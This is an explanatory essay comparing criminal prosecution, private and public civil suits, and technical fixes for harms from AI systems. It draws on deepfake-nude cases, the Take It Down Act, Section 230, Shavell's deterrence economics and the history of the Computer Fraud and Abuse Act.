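# Criminal, civil and technical remedies for AI harms: how to choose between them

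## What are criminal, civil and technical remedies, and how do they differ?

Remedies for harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, in the broad sense of the word, can be criminal, civil or technical. A prosecutor can seek to punish whoever caused the harm. The injured person or a public authority can ask a civil court to make that party pay or stop. Engineers can change the system, or the website that spreads its output, so that the harm ends or does not recur. The choice matters because punishing the offender may do nothing for the victim, and a remedy that helps the victim may not prevent the offender from causing harm again.

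Suppose a man copies a photograph from a former colleague's social media page, uses an app to turn it into a realistic nude picture, and posts the result on a public website under her name. A prosecutor could charge him. If a jury convicts him, he may go to prison and will have a criminal record, but any copies other people have made will remain. The woman could sue him for damages and for an order to delete the picture, but she would have to find him first and pay a lawyer during the case. The attorney general, her state's chief legal officer, could sue the company behind the app. That suit might end the app's business, but any penalties would probably go to the state treasury. The website could take the picture down the same afternoon, and the app's maker could block such requests. These steps are the quickest help she can get, but they don't penalize the man.

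### Who starts each remedy, and what it takes

A prosecution is a case that the state brings to punish a crime. The victim can report the crime, but the prosecutor decides whether to charge anyone, and must then prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, covers pictures like the one above. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), when the picture is a fake of an adult, the prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent, and either intended harm or caused it. The picture must also show nothing that the person voluntarily exposed in public, and nothing of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

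A criminal case can take more than a year even without a trial. Federal agents arrested James Strahler of Ohio in June 2025, and his guilty plea the following April made him the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026, 15 months after his arrest (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it is a poor guide to the likely punishment for a single faked picture.

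In a private civil suit, the injured person brings the claim and only has to prove that it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, a preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence leaves a 70 per cent chance that the defendant posted an intimate picture, he should lose a civil case but be acquitted in a criminal one. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which dates from 2022, a successful plaintiff recovers either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The court can also order the defendant to stop displaying the image and let the plaintiff sue under a pseudonym. If she chooses the fixed sum, she doesn't have to put a dollar figure on her humiliation. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman whose private video was allegedly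 posted on Facebook gave up any claim to actual damages and asked for the $150,000.

That video was real. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unsettled whether the 2022 section also covers faked images. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, would settle this by letting the person depicted sue anyone who knowingly makes such a forgery while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that she did not consent and was likely to suffer harm. It would give her ten years to sue and raise the fixed sum to $250,000 if the forgery is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by mid-November, according to CBS News in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Until it becomes law, a victim's right to sue over a fake depends largely on her state.

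A right to sue also helps victims less than it appears to. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* says that civil suits over intimate images are slow and expensive, that they can make victims relive the trauma, and that often nobody can identify the publisher. Kadri and West, in *Deepfake Torts*, surveyed the legislation of all 50 states and found that legislators often turn to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. They concluded that tort law copes badly with anonymous makers and with images that spread very quickly. Their suggested additions include claims against the companies that enable deepfakes, and lawsuits by public officials.

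Those officials bring public civil enforcement cases. An attorney general, a city attorney or an agency sues for civil penalties, repayment of profits or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Nobody goes to prison, and the standard of proof is usually the civil one. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used this route in August 2024 against the operators of 16 websites that generate fake nudes, and the number had grown to 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). By June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or inaccessible from California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to a permanent ban and $100,000 in civil penalties (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The money went to the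 city, and those terms gave no share to the women in the pictures, though they had spent nothing and had not needed to trace anyone.

A technical remedy is a change to a machine or a website rather than a third branch of law, and it can be brought about in several ways. A company may act on its own, as some domain registrars (the firms that sell web addresses) did when they helped San Francisco take sites down. A statute may require the change. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. A civil court may order it, as in the Briver judgment. Criminal process can also bring it about. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized the web addresses of sites that published fake nudes, as described in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

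How much lawful activity a technical change restricts depends partly on whether a company chooses the change or a law requires it. Minnesota has passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology-policy site Techdirt, thinks nudify apps deserve social shunning but called the ban badly drafted and far too broad. A company can correct a clumsy filter in its own product the next day, but if the filter is written into law, the legislature has to amend the law.

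| Remedy | Who starts it | What they must prove | What it can do | How long it takes | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | Every element of a crime, usually including a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines, a criminal record, forfeiture of property | Often over a year | The offender's punishment; sometimes repayment of losses |
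| Private civil suit | The injured person | A legal wrong, on the balance of probabilities | Damages, legal costs, an injunction | Months to years, though an emergency order can come in days | Money, if the defendant has any, and control of the case |
| Public civil enforcement | An attorney general, city attorney or agency | A breach of a statute, usually on the balance of probabilities and often without proof of intent | Civil penalties, repayment of profits, an injunction | Nine months to the first San Francisco judgment; longer for the other defendants | An end to the conduct, usually without money |
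| Technical change | The company, or a legislature or court that compels it | Nothing if voluntary; otherwise whatever the statute or claim requires | Removal, blocking, redesign | Hours or days for a removal; longer for a redesign | Relief wherever the change reaches, and none elsewhere |

These remedies can be used together. The man in the example could face a criminal charge and a lawsuit over the same picture, and the website could also delete it.

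### States of mind

How blameworthy a person is depends heavily on their state of mind, and lawyers rank the possible states. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires.

A person acts with intent when harm is their purpose, as when a user tells an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running code with little human direction) to break into a hospital's records and lock them for ransom. Knowledge is a lower standard. Someone who posts a faked nude of a colleague as a joke may not want to hurt her, but knows what the picture shows and that she never agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service explains that proof of knowledge typically means evidence of actual awareness, although courts have sometimes accepted "willful blindness", where a person deliberately avoids finding out. Recklessness is knowingly disregarding a serious and unjustified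 risk. For example, managers at a chatbot company are reckless if they read reports that their product keeps inventing criminal convictions for real people and leave it running unchanged.

A firm can be negligent without being aware of the risk. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent delete files without the access limits that a careful firm would set, and the agent wipes a customer's accounts. Nobody at the firm foresaw this, but a reasonable firm would have. Under strict liability, the lowest standard, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. The firm pays for the wiped accounts even if it set every sensible limit and tested the agent thoroughly.

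Criminal statutes mostly require intent, knowledge or recklessness, while civil law uses the full range of fault standards. The level of fault required is separate from the standard of proof. For example, the federal civil claim over intimate images requires at least recklessness about consent, which is demanding for a civil claim, but the plaintiff has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities. For a company, a single document, such as an internal test report that a manager read and ignored, may be enough to raise a case from negligence to recklessness.

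### From developer to victim

Several parties usually stand between an AI model and the person it harms. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user operates that product. A platform may then carry the output to an audience that includes people who know the victim. The model does not count as a party. Techdirt reported that in August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that under the main American hacking law a person, never the AI agent, does the "accessing", which leaves the hard question of which person.

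One corporate group can hold most of these roles at once. Grok is made by an AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX, and people use it through X, the social network in the same group, where its pictures also circulate. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of these companies under consumer-protection statutes on 23 November 2026. Virginia's complaint alleges that the defendants removed safeguards that are standard in the industry and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that the individuals who create such material should be prosecuted. The states are therefore seeking a civil remedy against the companies, while the subsidiary wants criminal remedies used against its users. Both can in principle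 be pursued, since a user's guilt does not show that the developer took reasonable care.

In the United States, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, often ends a lawsuit before a court examines the harm. It bars most civil claims that treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a service for content the service created or helped to develop, and it does not apply to federal criminal law. It is an open question whether Section 230 covers text or images that a company's own model generates.

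Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies this test to AI and presents arguments on both sides. A model that invents an accusation has produced a statement no other person made, which suggests the company is its author. But a chatbot responds only to user prompts and draws on other people's text, much like the search snippets and autocomplete suggestions that courts have protected. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a briefing from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the company keeps its protection when the tool gathers what is already online and loses it when the tool makes something up. The group concedes a wide grey area where user and model both contribute. A faked nude seems to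 be mostly the tool's fabrication, since the body in the picture was not in the photograph the user uploaded, though a defendant would answer that the user requested the image.

The few rulings so far depend on what the AI did. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 decision that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a court refused to apply Section 230 in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook, because Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write them. Meta's defence succeeded in a parallel case, where the plaintiffs complained about the algorithm that spread the advertisements. The plaintiffs who had overcome the Section 230 defence later lost because federal securities law displaced their claims. Some companies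 may not expect the defence to work for chatbots. According to a commentator who spoke to Fortune (2025), Character.AI had not raised it in a lawsuit against the company.

Early rulings on Section 230 protection now matter more. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) describes an August 2026 decision that a company denied this protection cannot appeal immediately. The company must keep defending the lawsuit, which a small service may be unable to afford.

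### Four questions for any AI harm

Which remedy suits a harm depends largely on the answers to four questions.

If nobody intended the harm or knowingly risked it, prosecution is mostly unavailable, leaving civil claims and technical change. Intent and knowledge can differ among those involved. The man who posted the picture knew what he was doing, but whether the app's developer knowingly risked the harm depends on what its staff had seen.

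The choice of remedy depends partly on whether money or a correction can undo the harm. A refund fixes a wrong bill, and a prompt retraction can repair some of the damage from a false statement. But according to the findings in the DEFIANCE Act, labelling a faked nude as fake does not reduce the harm, because the victim has lost control of her likeness whether or not viewers are fooled. When a harm can't be repaired, preventing it matters more.

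*Can the responsible party be found and made to pay?* Some defendants are judgment-proof, meaning victims cannot collect damages from them because they are too poor or too hard to find. Victims of fake nudes often cannot tell which site made the picture because it carries no identifying marks, as a San Francisco official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

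*Who could have prevented it most easily?* Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so if one had refused, he would probably have used another. Grok, by contrast, made image generation available to tens of millions of people through a single product. If Virginia's allegations are right, the easiest precaution there was to leave the usual safeguards on.

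## When does the threat of punishment deter better than having to pay?

The threat of prison deters better than the threat of damages when offenders are too poor or too hard to catch to worry about paying. Damages usually give a company reason to avoid causing harm if it has assets and its victims know who harmed them. Damages also cost society far less than prison. Neither threat works well against a harm so large that it would bankrupt whoever caused it.

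### Expected sanctions

The standard account comes from an economist, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the satisfaction he expects from it exceeds what he could get by spending his time on something else. Becker wrote the expected satisfaction, or utility, as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offence brings in (including any pleasure), f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. Some people care only about the average outcome and are indifferent to how widely outcomes vary around it. Economists call them risk-neutral. For a risk-neutral person the offence is worth Y − pf. If G is the gain over what he could have earned lawfully and F is the sanction, the threat deters him only if

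p × F > G

*Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives a similar rule for damages. If a firm does harm H and pays for it with probability p, damages must equal H/p for the firm to bear the full cost on average. A criminal fine above G/p is meant to stop the act altogether, while damages of H/p let the firm carry on if the activity is worth more than the harm. Damages above H/p can make the firm give up something useful.

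Repayment of profits, which attorneys general often seek, deters less than either. In Shavell's example, an act earns $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the court underestimates the gain by only $50, the wrongdoer still comes out ahead. Imperfect detection weakens deterrence much further. An operator who has to repay his profits one time in four keeps three quarters of them on average.

A fine moves money from the offender to the state, whereas a prison needs buildings and staff, takes the prisoner out of work and makes him suffer. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, therefore looked for cases where the fine needed to deter would exceed the offender's assets. Such cases are more likely when he has little money, when he will probably escape punishment and when he stands to gain a lot. Severe harm strengthens the case for prison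 because preventing it is worth more. Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, argued that a court should use the largest fine the offender can pay before it considers prison.

The threat of having to pay is a weak deterrent for people with few assets, even when the crime is murder. When Shavell wrote in 2003, the median American household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of about $9,000, and about 42 per cent of reported murders led to prison. A purely financial penalty would therefore have cost a typical young murderer less than $3,800 on average, even if it took everything they owned.

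### A fraudster with a cloned voice

Voice-cloning software can imitate a person's voice from a recording. A fraudster can use it to pose as an accounts clerk's chief executive or a grandfather's grandson on the phone and ask for an urgent transfer. Suppose one such call brings in $50,000, police catch the caller one time in 50, and his total assets are $10,000.

To deter him, the fine would have to exceed $50,000 × 50, or $2.5 million. Taking everything he owns would make his expected cost only $200. Even if he still had the whole $50,000 when police arrested him, the court could take only $60,000, for an expected cost of $1,200.

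Prison can fill the gap in principle. The table assumes that he would give up $100,000 to avoid a year in prison, that he dreads every year equally, and that the court takes his $10,000 as well.

| Chance that police catch him | Fine needed to deter | Prison term needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Over $2.5 million | About 25 years |
| 1 in 25 | Over $1.25 million | About 12 years |
| 1 in 10 | Over $500,000 | About 5 years |
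| 1 in 4 | Over $200,000 | About 2 years |

If a thief who steals $50,000 has a one in 50 chance of being caught, the sentence needed to deter him is longer than many courts would think fair. Better policing raises his chance of being caught, so a shorter sentence that a judge might impose can deter him.

The one-in-fifty figure is an assumption, but the odds of being jailed for ordinary theft make it plausible. From Justice Department data published in 2001, Shavell calculated that 19 per cent of reported larcenies led to arrest and prosecution, 71 per cent of those to conviction and 63 per cent of the convictions to incarceration. About 8 per cent of reported larcenies therefore ended in incarceration. If victims reported only one theft in four, the rate for all thefts would be about 2 per cent, or one in 50. No witness sees a caller who uses a cloned voice, and he may live in another country,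 so he could well be more likely than a shoplifter to escape punishment.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) argues that private lawsuits work when victims know who injured them, as they do in most accidents and broken contracts. When the culprit is hard to find, the state has the advantage because it can run databases that no single victim would pay for and can use force to gather evidence and make arrests. Voice cloning removes a clue that telephone fraud used to leave, because the voice the victim recognised belongs to someone other than the caller.

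Prison also prevents crime by physically stopping offenders, even if the threat of it deters no one. If the caller commits one fraud a month, each year he spends in prison prevents $600,000 of losses. Shavell's *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (2015) showed that imprisonment can bring this benefit however low the probability of sanctions, whereas deterrence may require a high probability and therefore a lot of spending on enforcement. But the benefit comes late, because if the chance of being caught is one in 50 per fraud, the caller would on average commit 50 frauds, worth $2.5 million, before police caught him. The benefit is also smaller if someone else takes over his list of targets, which is easier when software does the impersonating.

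Prevention lowers the caller's expected gain. If the clerk's bank delays unusual transfers until someone rings back on a known number, and this defeats nine in ten of the caller's attempts, the average call earns $5,000 instead of $50,000, and the fine needed to deter him falls from $2.5 million to $250,000. That is still far more than he owns, but the smaller gain gives him less reason to take even a small risk of prison. The bank also does not need to know who he is.

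### A firm that can pay

Having to pay deters a solvent company much better. Imagine that a lender's AI model overcharges customers by $2 million, and that customers or regulators discover this kind of error one time in four. An audit costing $1 million would have prevented it. If the lender expects to repay only the $2 million when the error is discovered, skipping the audit costs it $500,000 on average, so it will skip the audit. Damages of $8 million, which the lender can pay, raise that average to $2 million and make the audit the cheaper choice without any threat of prison.

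Damages of $20 million would be too high, because the lender would face an average cost of $5 million for a $2 million harm and might withdraw a model that served most customers well. Overreach caused by high damages is more likely under strict liability, where even a careful firm pays. Under a fault rule that courts applied without mistakes, a careful firm would owe nothing and have no reason to withdraw the model.

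The damages multiplier should depend on how likely the harm is to stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allowed a possible exception for people who profit from malice. An AI model that takes a few dollars from each of thousands of accounts meets the test, but a delivery robot that knocks someone over on a busy street does not, because the victim and bystanders can read the company's name on its side. American courts also consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which Polinsky and Shavell found hard to reconcile with deterrence.

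In practice a court has to guess the odds of detection. If the lender's chance of being caught were one in ten, damages of $8 million would cost it only $800,000 on average. That is less than the $1 million audit, so it would go back to skipping the audit. Shavell conceded that these probabilities are often hard to determine and easy to dispute. He also noted that people may think it unfair to multiply a penalty just because others got away with the same thing.

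There is evidence that extra damages deter less than this arithmetic implies. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant deterrent effect in accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries or insurance performance. The result counts against punitive damages as American courts award them. Viscusi described the awards as more or less random, and a random penalty gives a firm little reason to take one precaution rather than another. The result is weaker evidence against a multiplier tied to the chance of escaping liability, which the states he compared had not tried.

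Whether a firm can pay the penalty matters as much as the multiplier. Shavell gave the example of a small polluter with $100,000 in assets that could prevent $25,000 of harm by spending $10,000. If the authorities trace the pollution one time in 20, the right penalty is $500,000, which is 20 times the harm and five times what the firm owns. Even a fine that took everything would cost the firm $5,000 on average, half the cost of the precaution. A two-person start-up that releases an AI agent without access limits is in a similar position.

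### A harm larger than the firm

Even a very large company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $5 million a year because it can't lose more than it has. Society would gain from a safety programme that removed the risk for $20 million a year, but the developer would lose money by paying for it.

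Shavell (2005) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do also take part in risky activities too often, because their victims bear part of the loss. They have less reason to insure as well. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone buying $100,000 of liability cover when 70% of the premium pays for liability he would never have had to meet himself. He may sensibly buy less cover or none. Owners can deliberately make the problem worse by putting the risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

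A criminal fine adds nothing here, since damages already take everything the developer has. Prison can still reach its executives, but the odds dilute that threat as well. If the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and prosecutors would convict the chief executive half the time, a 20-year sentence amounts to less than four expected days in prison for each year of running the risk. (Legislators who write prison terms into AI bills usually attach them to conduct before any disaster, which changes the odds.)

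The better-founded answer is to require precautions before anything goes wrong. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared such rules with lawsuits after the harm on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The overcharging lender understands its own model better than any regulator could and has the money to pay, so liability suits it, provided that damages allow for the chance that it escapes suit. The developer in the disaster case may also know its model better, but its inability to pay outweighs the other considerations when the potential loss is ten times the company's value.

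Penalties for skipping a precaution also ease the problem of limited assets. Under what Shavell called act-based liability, the penalty equals the expected harm and is due whether or not the harm occurs. In his example, an act with a 10 per cent chance of doing $1,000 of damage carries a $100 penalty. For the developer, the penalty for omitting the safety programme would be $50 million, or $100 million if inspectors catch half of all omissions. A $5 billion company can pay either. But the regulator has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and if its estimate is ten times too low, the penalty will be too.

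Neither regulation nor liability is good enough alone when regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), found that using both together is generally best. A safety rule can set a minimum, while the threat of losing the whole company still gives its owners some reason to do more than the rule requires.

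### Certainty against severity

In the simplest version of the theory, doubling the chance of punishment deters as well as doubling the punishment. A 20 per cent chance of a $500 fine costs an offender $100 on average, and doubling either number raises that to $200. A government that wanted to save money would therefore hire fewer investigators and raise the penalties. A $10,000 fine that one offender in 100 pays would deter as well as a $1,000 fine that one in ten pays, and would need far less policing.

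Evidence on actual crime, however, suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Becker had already noted that people with judicial experience thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its size, and that no prominent theory explained why. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, summarised a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later narrowed the claim in *Deterrence* to the certainty of apprehension, meaning the chance that police will catch the offender, and held that the severity of what follows matters much less. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2025) ranked likelihood first as a deterrent, speed second and severity last.

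The most direct support comes from studies of policing. Durlauf and Nagin reported that these studies consistently link more police to less crime, presumably because people see a greater risk of arrest. They tentatively concluded that very long mandatory prison terms, such as those under California's "three strikes" law for repeat offenders, are hard to justify as deterrents. They also tentatively concluded that governments could probably reduce crime without spending more by shortening sentences and spending the savings on policing.

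Caution is sensible because the deterrent effect of prison sentences is hard to measure. A long sentence keeps the offender off the street, so crime can fall after sentences rise even if the threat deterred nobody. Places with a lot of crime may also raise their penalties in response, which makes harsh penalties look useless or even harmful. Shavell noted both problems but judged that, on the weight of the evidence, higher expected sanctions reduce crime, although some studies found only small effects.

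Several features of punishment could explain why making it more severe deters less than expected. Many offenders can't pay a larger fine, so raising it changes nothing for them. Each added year in prison may also deter less than the one before. If the first year is the worst, because of the shock and the stigma, and the second is half as bad, a certain one-year term deters more than an even chance of two years. Fines work the other way for people who dislike financial risk, who are deterred more by a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than by a 40 per cent chance of losing $500. Offenders who think mainly about the present will also give little weight to the tenth year of a sentence.

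For AI-enabled fraud, this favours spending money on tracing calls and payments over raising maximum sentences. The same reasoning suggests that steady arrests would deter other makers of sexual deepfakes more than James Strahler's 15 years will. This inference is weakened, however, because most research on police presence concerns crimes that officers can interrupt or witness, and patrols don't affect a fraudster working from a laptop abroad. The more general finding about the chance of arrest still applies, but for remote crime that chance depends on banks, telephone companies and foreign police forces.

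### Misjudged odds

All these calculations depend on how likely the offender thinks punishment is. Enforcement agencies rarely publish the odds, and Shavell observed that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. If the voice-cloning fraudster thinks that police catch one caller in 500, the fine needed to deter him rises to $25 million. If he thinks they catch one in five, $250,000 would be enough, but he doesn't have that much either.

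Experience shifts these beliefs too. Being punished can make a person more cautious only if he was unsure of the odds of being caught. A caller who has committed 20 frauds without trouble will probably conclude that the risk is negligible. An early arrest, even with a light sentence, may therefore deter him more than a severe sentence years later. A new fraud squad that nobody hears about will deter nobody until it starts making arrests.

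### Staff who do not pay the fine

A company can weigh an $8 million liability against a $1 million audit, but a manager decides whether to order it. She may earn a $200,000 bonus for launching on time and leave before any case comes to court. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* that large awards against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers without increasing the punishment of the employees responsible. The firm can withhold her bonus or dismiss her, but it can't recover $8 million from her.

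Making the manager personally liable addresses this directly. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, her penalty must exceed $800,000 to outweigh her bonus. If she has $300,000 in savings and would give up $500,000 to avoid a year in prison, a fine equal to her savings and a one-year sentence would together be about enough. Prison makes sense for the same reason as it does for the fraudster, but her sentence is far shorter because discovery is likelier. A criminal fine on the manager or the firm is also harder to pass on than damages, since the defendant generally can't insure against it or deduct it from taxable income.

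The threat of punishment can also deter useful conduct, because courts make mistakes. Shavell's example is a lost hiker who stays out of an empty cabin with a telephone because he fears a conviction for breaking in. An engineer who fears prison for an honest misjudgment may likewise refuse to work on a useful but risky product. Requiring proof that she knew of the danger reduces that fear but also makes convictions rarer. Shavell thought that corporations usually have enough assets for civil liability to control them, even when an officer deliberately leaves out a safety warning that would have saved lives. His view is strongest where the firm disciplines its own staff and weakest where the people who profited have already left. Viscusi's result for punitive damages is also a reason not to assume, without measuring it, that personal liability would work as the arithmetic suggests.

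### Firms that hide incidents

Multiplying damages to allow for the chance of escape discourages wrongdoers from reporting themselves, which makes detection worse. The lender that discovers its own $2 million overcharge faces an average cost of $2 million if it keeps quiet and the full $8 million for certain if it reports itself, so it will stay silent.

The remedy is to charge firms less when they report their own errors than when investigators catch them. If the lender pays $1.9 million when it reports the error and $8 million when somebody else finds it, it does slightly better by reporting than by staying silent. It still has almost as much reason to prevent the error, because its expected bill falls by only 5 per cent. Customers get their money back sooner, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation. The discount fails if reporting also exposes the firm's staff to prosecution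 for the original mistake, since the people who decide whether to report would then be risking prison to save the company money.

Criminal law can punish the cover-up of an accident rather than the accident itself. Shavell noted that a hit-and-run driver is harder to deter than one who stops, as is a firm that destroys evidence of pollution compared with one that pollutes openly. He concluded that concealment calls for a higher penalty, possibly including prison, even when the harm was unintended. Under such a rule, an AI company could report an accident and owe only compensation, while an executive who ordered the logs deleted would risk a criminal record.

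## What did forty years of computer-crime law get wrong, and what did it get right?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, gave prosecutors a workable charge against people who break into computers. But Congress never defined the law's central phrase, "without authorization", and for about twenty years some courts read the law so broadly that employees and web users risked prosecution for breaking a company's rules. The Supreme Court removed most of that risk in 2021.

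### A crime without a definition

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984, a year after the release of *WarGames*, in which a teenager unknowingly connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan reportedly watched the film and asked his advisers whether that could really happen, according to *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress (Berris, 2023).

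The 1984 law covered only obtaining national security secrets, obtaining financial records, and tampering with government computers. According to *Debugging the CFAA's Hybrid Structure* (Sgarro, 2020), Congress expected existing laws to cover ordinary theft and fraud by computer, but not wrongs that involved only "magnetic impulses". Prosecutors used the 1984 law against just one person. In 1986 Congress added crimes of fraud, damage and password trafficking. It also raised the required state of mind for obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to protect people who opened someone else's files by accident.

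Later amendments removed most of the other limits. Since 1996 the law has covered information of any kind on any computer used in interstate commerce, which courts take to include anything connected to the internet. Courts count reading something on a screen as obtaining it. Only the lack of authorization now separates a crime from ordinary browsing, and the statute does not define "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain", but leaves open who decides what a person is entitled to.

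The intent requirement does not exclude trivial violations. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to access a computer without authorization, but not that he meant to steal, defraud or do harm. If breaking an office rule makes access unauthorized, an employee who checks the football scores despite knowing the rule against personal browsing has the intent required for the crime.

### How a lawsuit could widen the crime

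In 1994 Congress gave people who suffered damage or loss from a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act the right to sue for compensation and an injunction. Computer crime was growing faster than the police could handle, and Congress hoped that private suits would add deterrence at little public cost. But Polinsky and Shavell argued that private suits work best when victims know who injured them. A company usually knows which former employee joined a competitor, but it rarely knows who broke into its network from abroad.

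Suppose a sales manager copies a client list from her work laptop the week before she joins a rival. Her employer sues her for breach of contract and adds a CFAA claim. Judges tend to read civil statutes generously so that injured people get a remedy, and this judge decides that a disloyal employee uses the laptop "without authorization". The employer wins damages. But the same words define the crime, and courts give the words of such a statute the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. A prosecutor can now cite the decision when charging somebody else.

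In 2001 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against Explorica, a travel company that had used a rival's confidential information to help it scrape the rival's public website (collect its pages automatically with a program). In 2006 the appeals court in Chicago held that an employee called Citrin lost his authority to use his work laptop when he disloyally deleted incriminating files from it. Both were civil suits, and Sgarro found that neither court gave much thought to criminal liability. In 2007 another appeals court relied on the Explorica ruling in a criminal case. By 2010 two appeals courts had upheld convictions of people who misused databases that their jobs allowed them to open.

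Matwyshyn and Pell (2019), in *Broken*, call this exchange "doctrinal swapping" and worry especially about its effect on contracts. Contract law generally lets a person break a promise and pay for the loss, and it has rules to protect people from terms they never had a fair chance to read. Neither helps much if the same breach can lead to prison. Matwyshyn and Pell estimated that someone who joined Facebook in May 2018 would have needed about ten hours to read the 125,000 words of terms that applied to them.

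Using the same wording for civil claims and prosecutions can also narrow a law, because under the rule of lenity courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In a 2009 civil case, the appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, refused to follow the Citrin ruling because its own reading would also govern prosecutions. It ruled for an employee who had emailed company documents to himself while planning a rival business. The appeals court in Virginia took the same approach in 2012 and dismissed an employer's claim against a man who allegedly used its documents to win a contract for a competitor. In *Reasonably Construing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to Avoid Overcriminalization*, Larkin (2013) approved of that result and pointed out that state law might still give the employer a remedy.

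What counted as a computer crime depended partly on which kind of case reached a court first and which judges heard it. For most of the 2010s, the same conduct could be a federal crime in Florida and lawful in California.

### The leading prosecutions

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) to demonstrate a security weakness. A mathematical error made it spread far faster than he planned, and it slowed about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Prosecutors charged him with intentionally accessing computers without authorization and so preventing authorized users from using them. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. In 1991 an appeals court in New York upheld the conviction. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant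 to enter the computers, but not that he meant to slow them.

In *United States v. Drew*, Lori Drew, an adult in Missouri, had posed on Myspace as a 16-year-old boy and flirted with a 13-year-old girl, Megan Meier. The "boy" then told Megan that the world would be a better place without her, and she killed herself. Federal prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed Myspace without authorization, because its terms of service required truthful registration details. Drew's cruelty made the charge tempting, but the same theory would have covered anyone who lied about their weight on a dating site. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours. In 2009 the judge set the verdict aside, because a crime based on breaching terms of service would give the police no guidance about which breaches mattered and would give ordinary users no warning.

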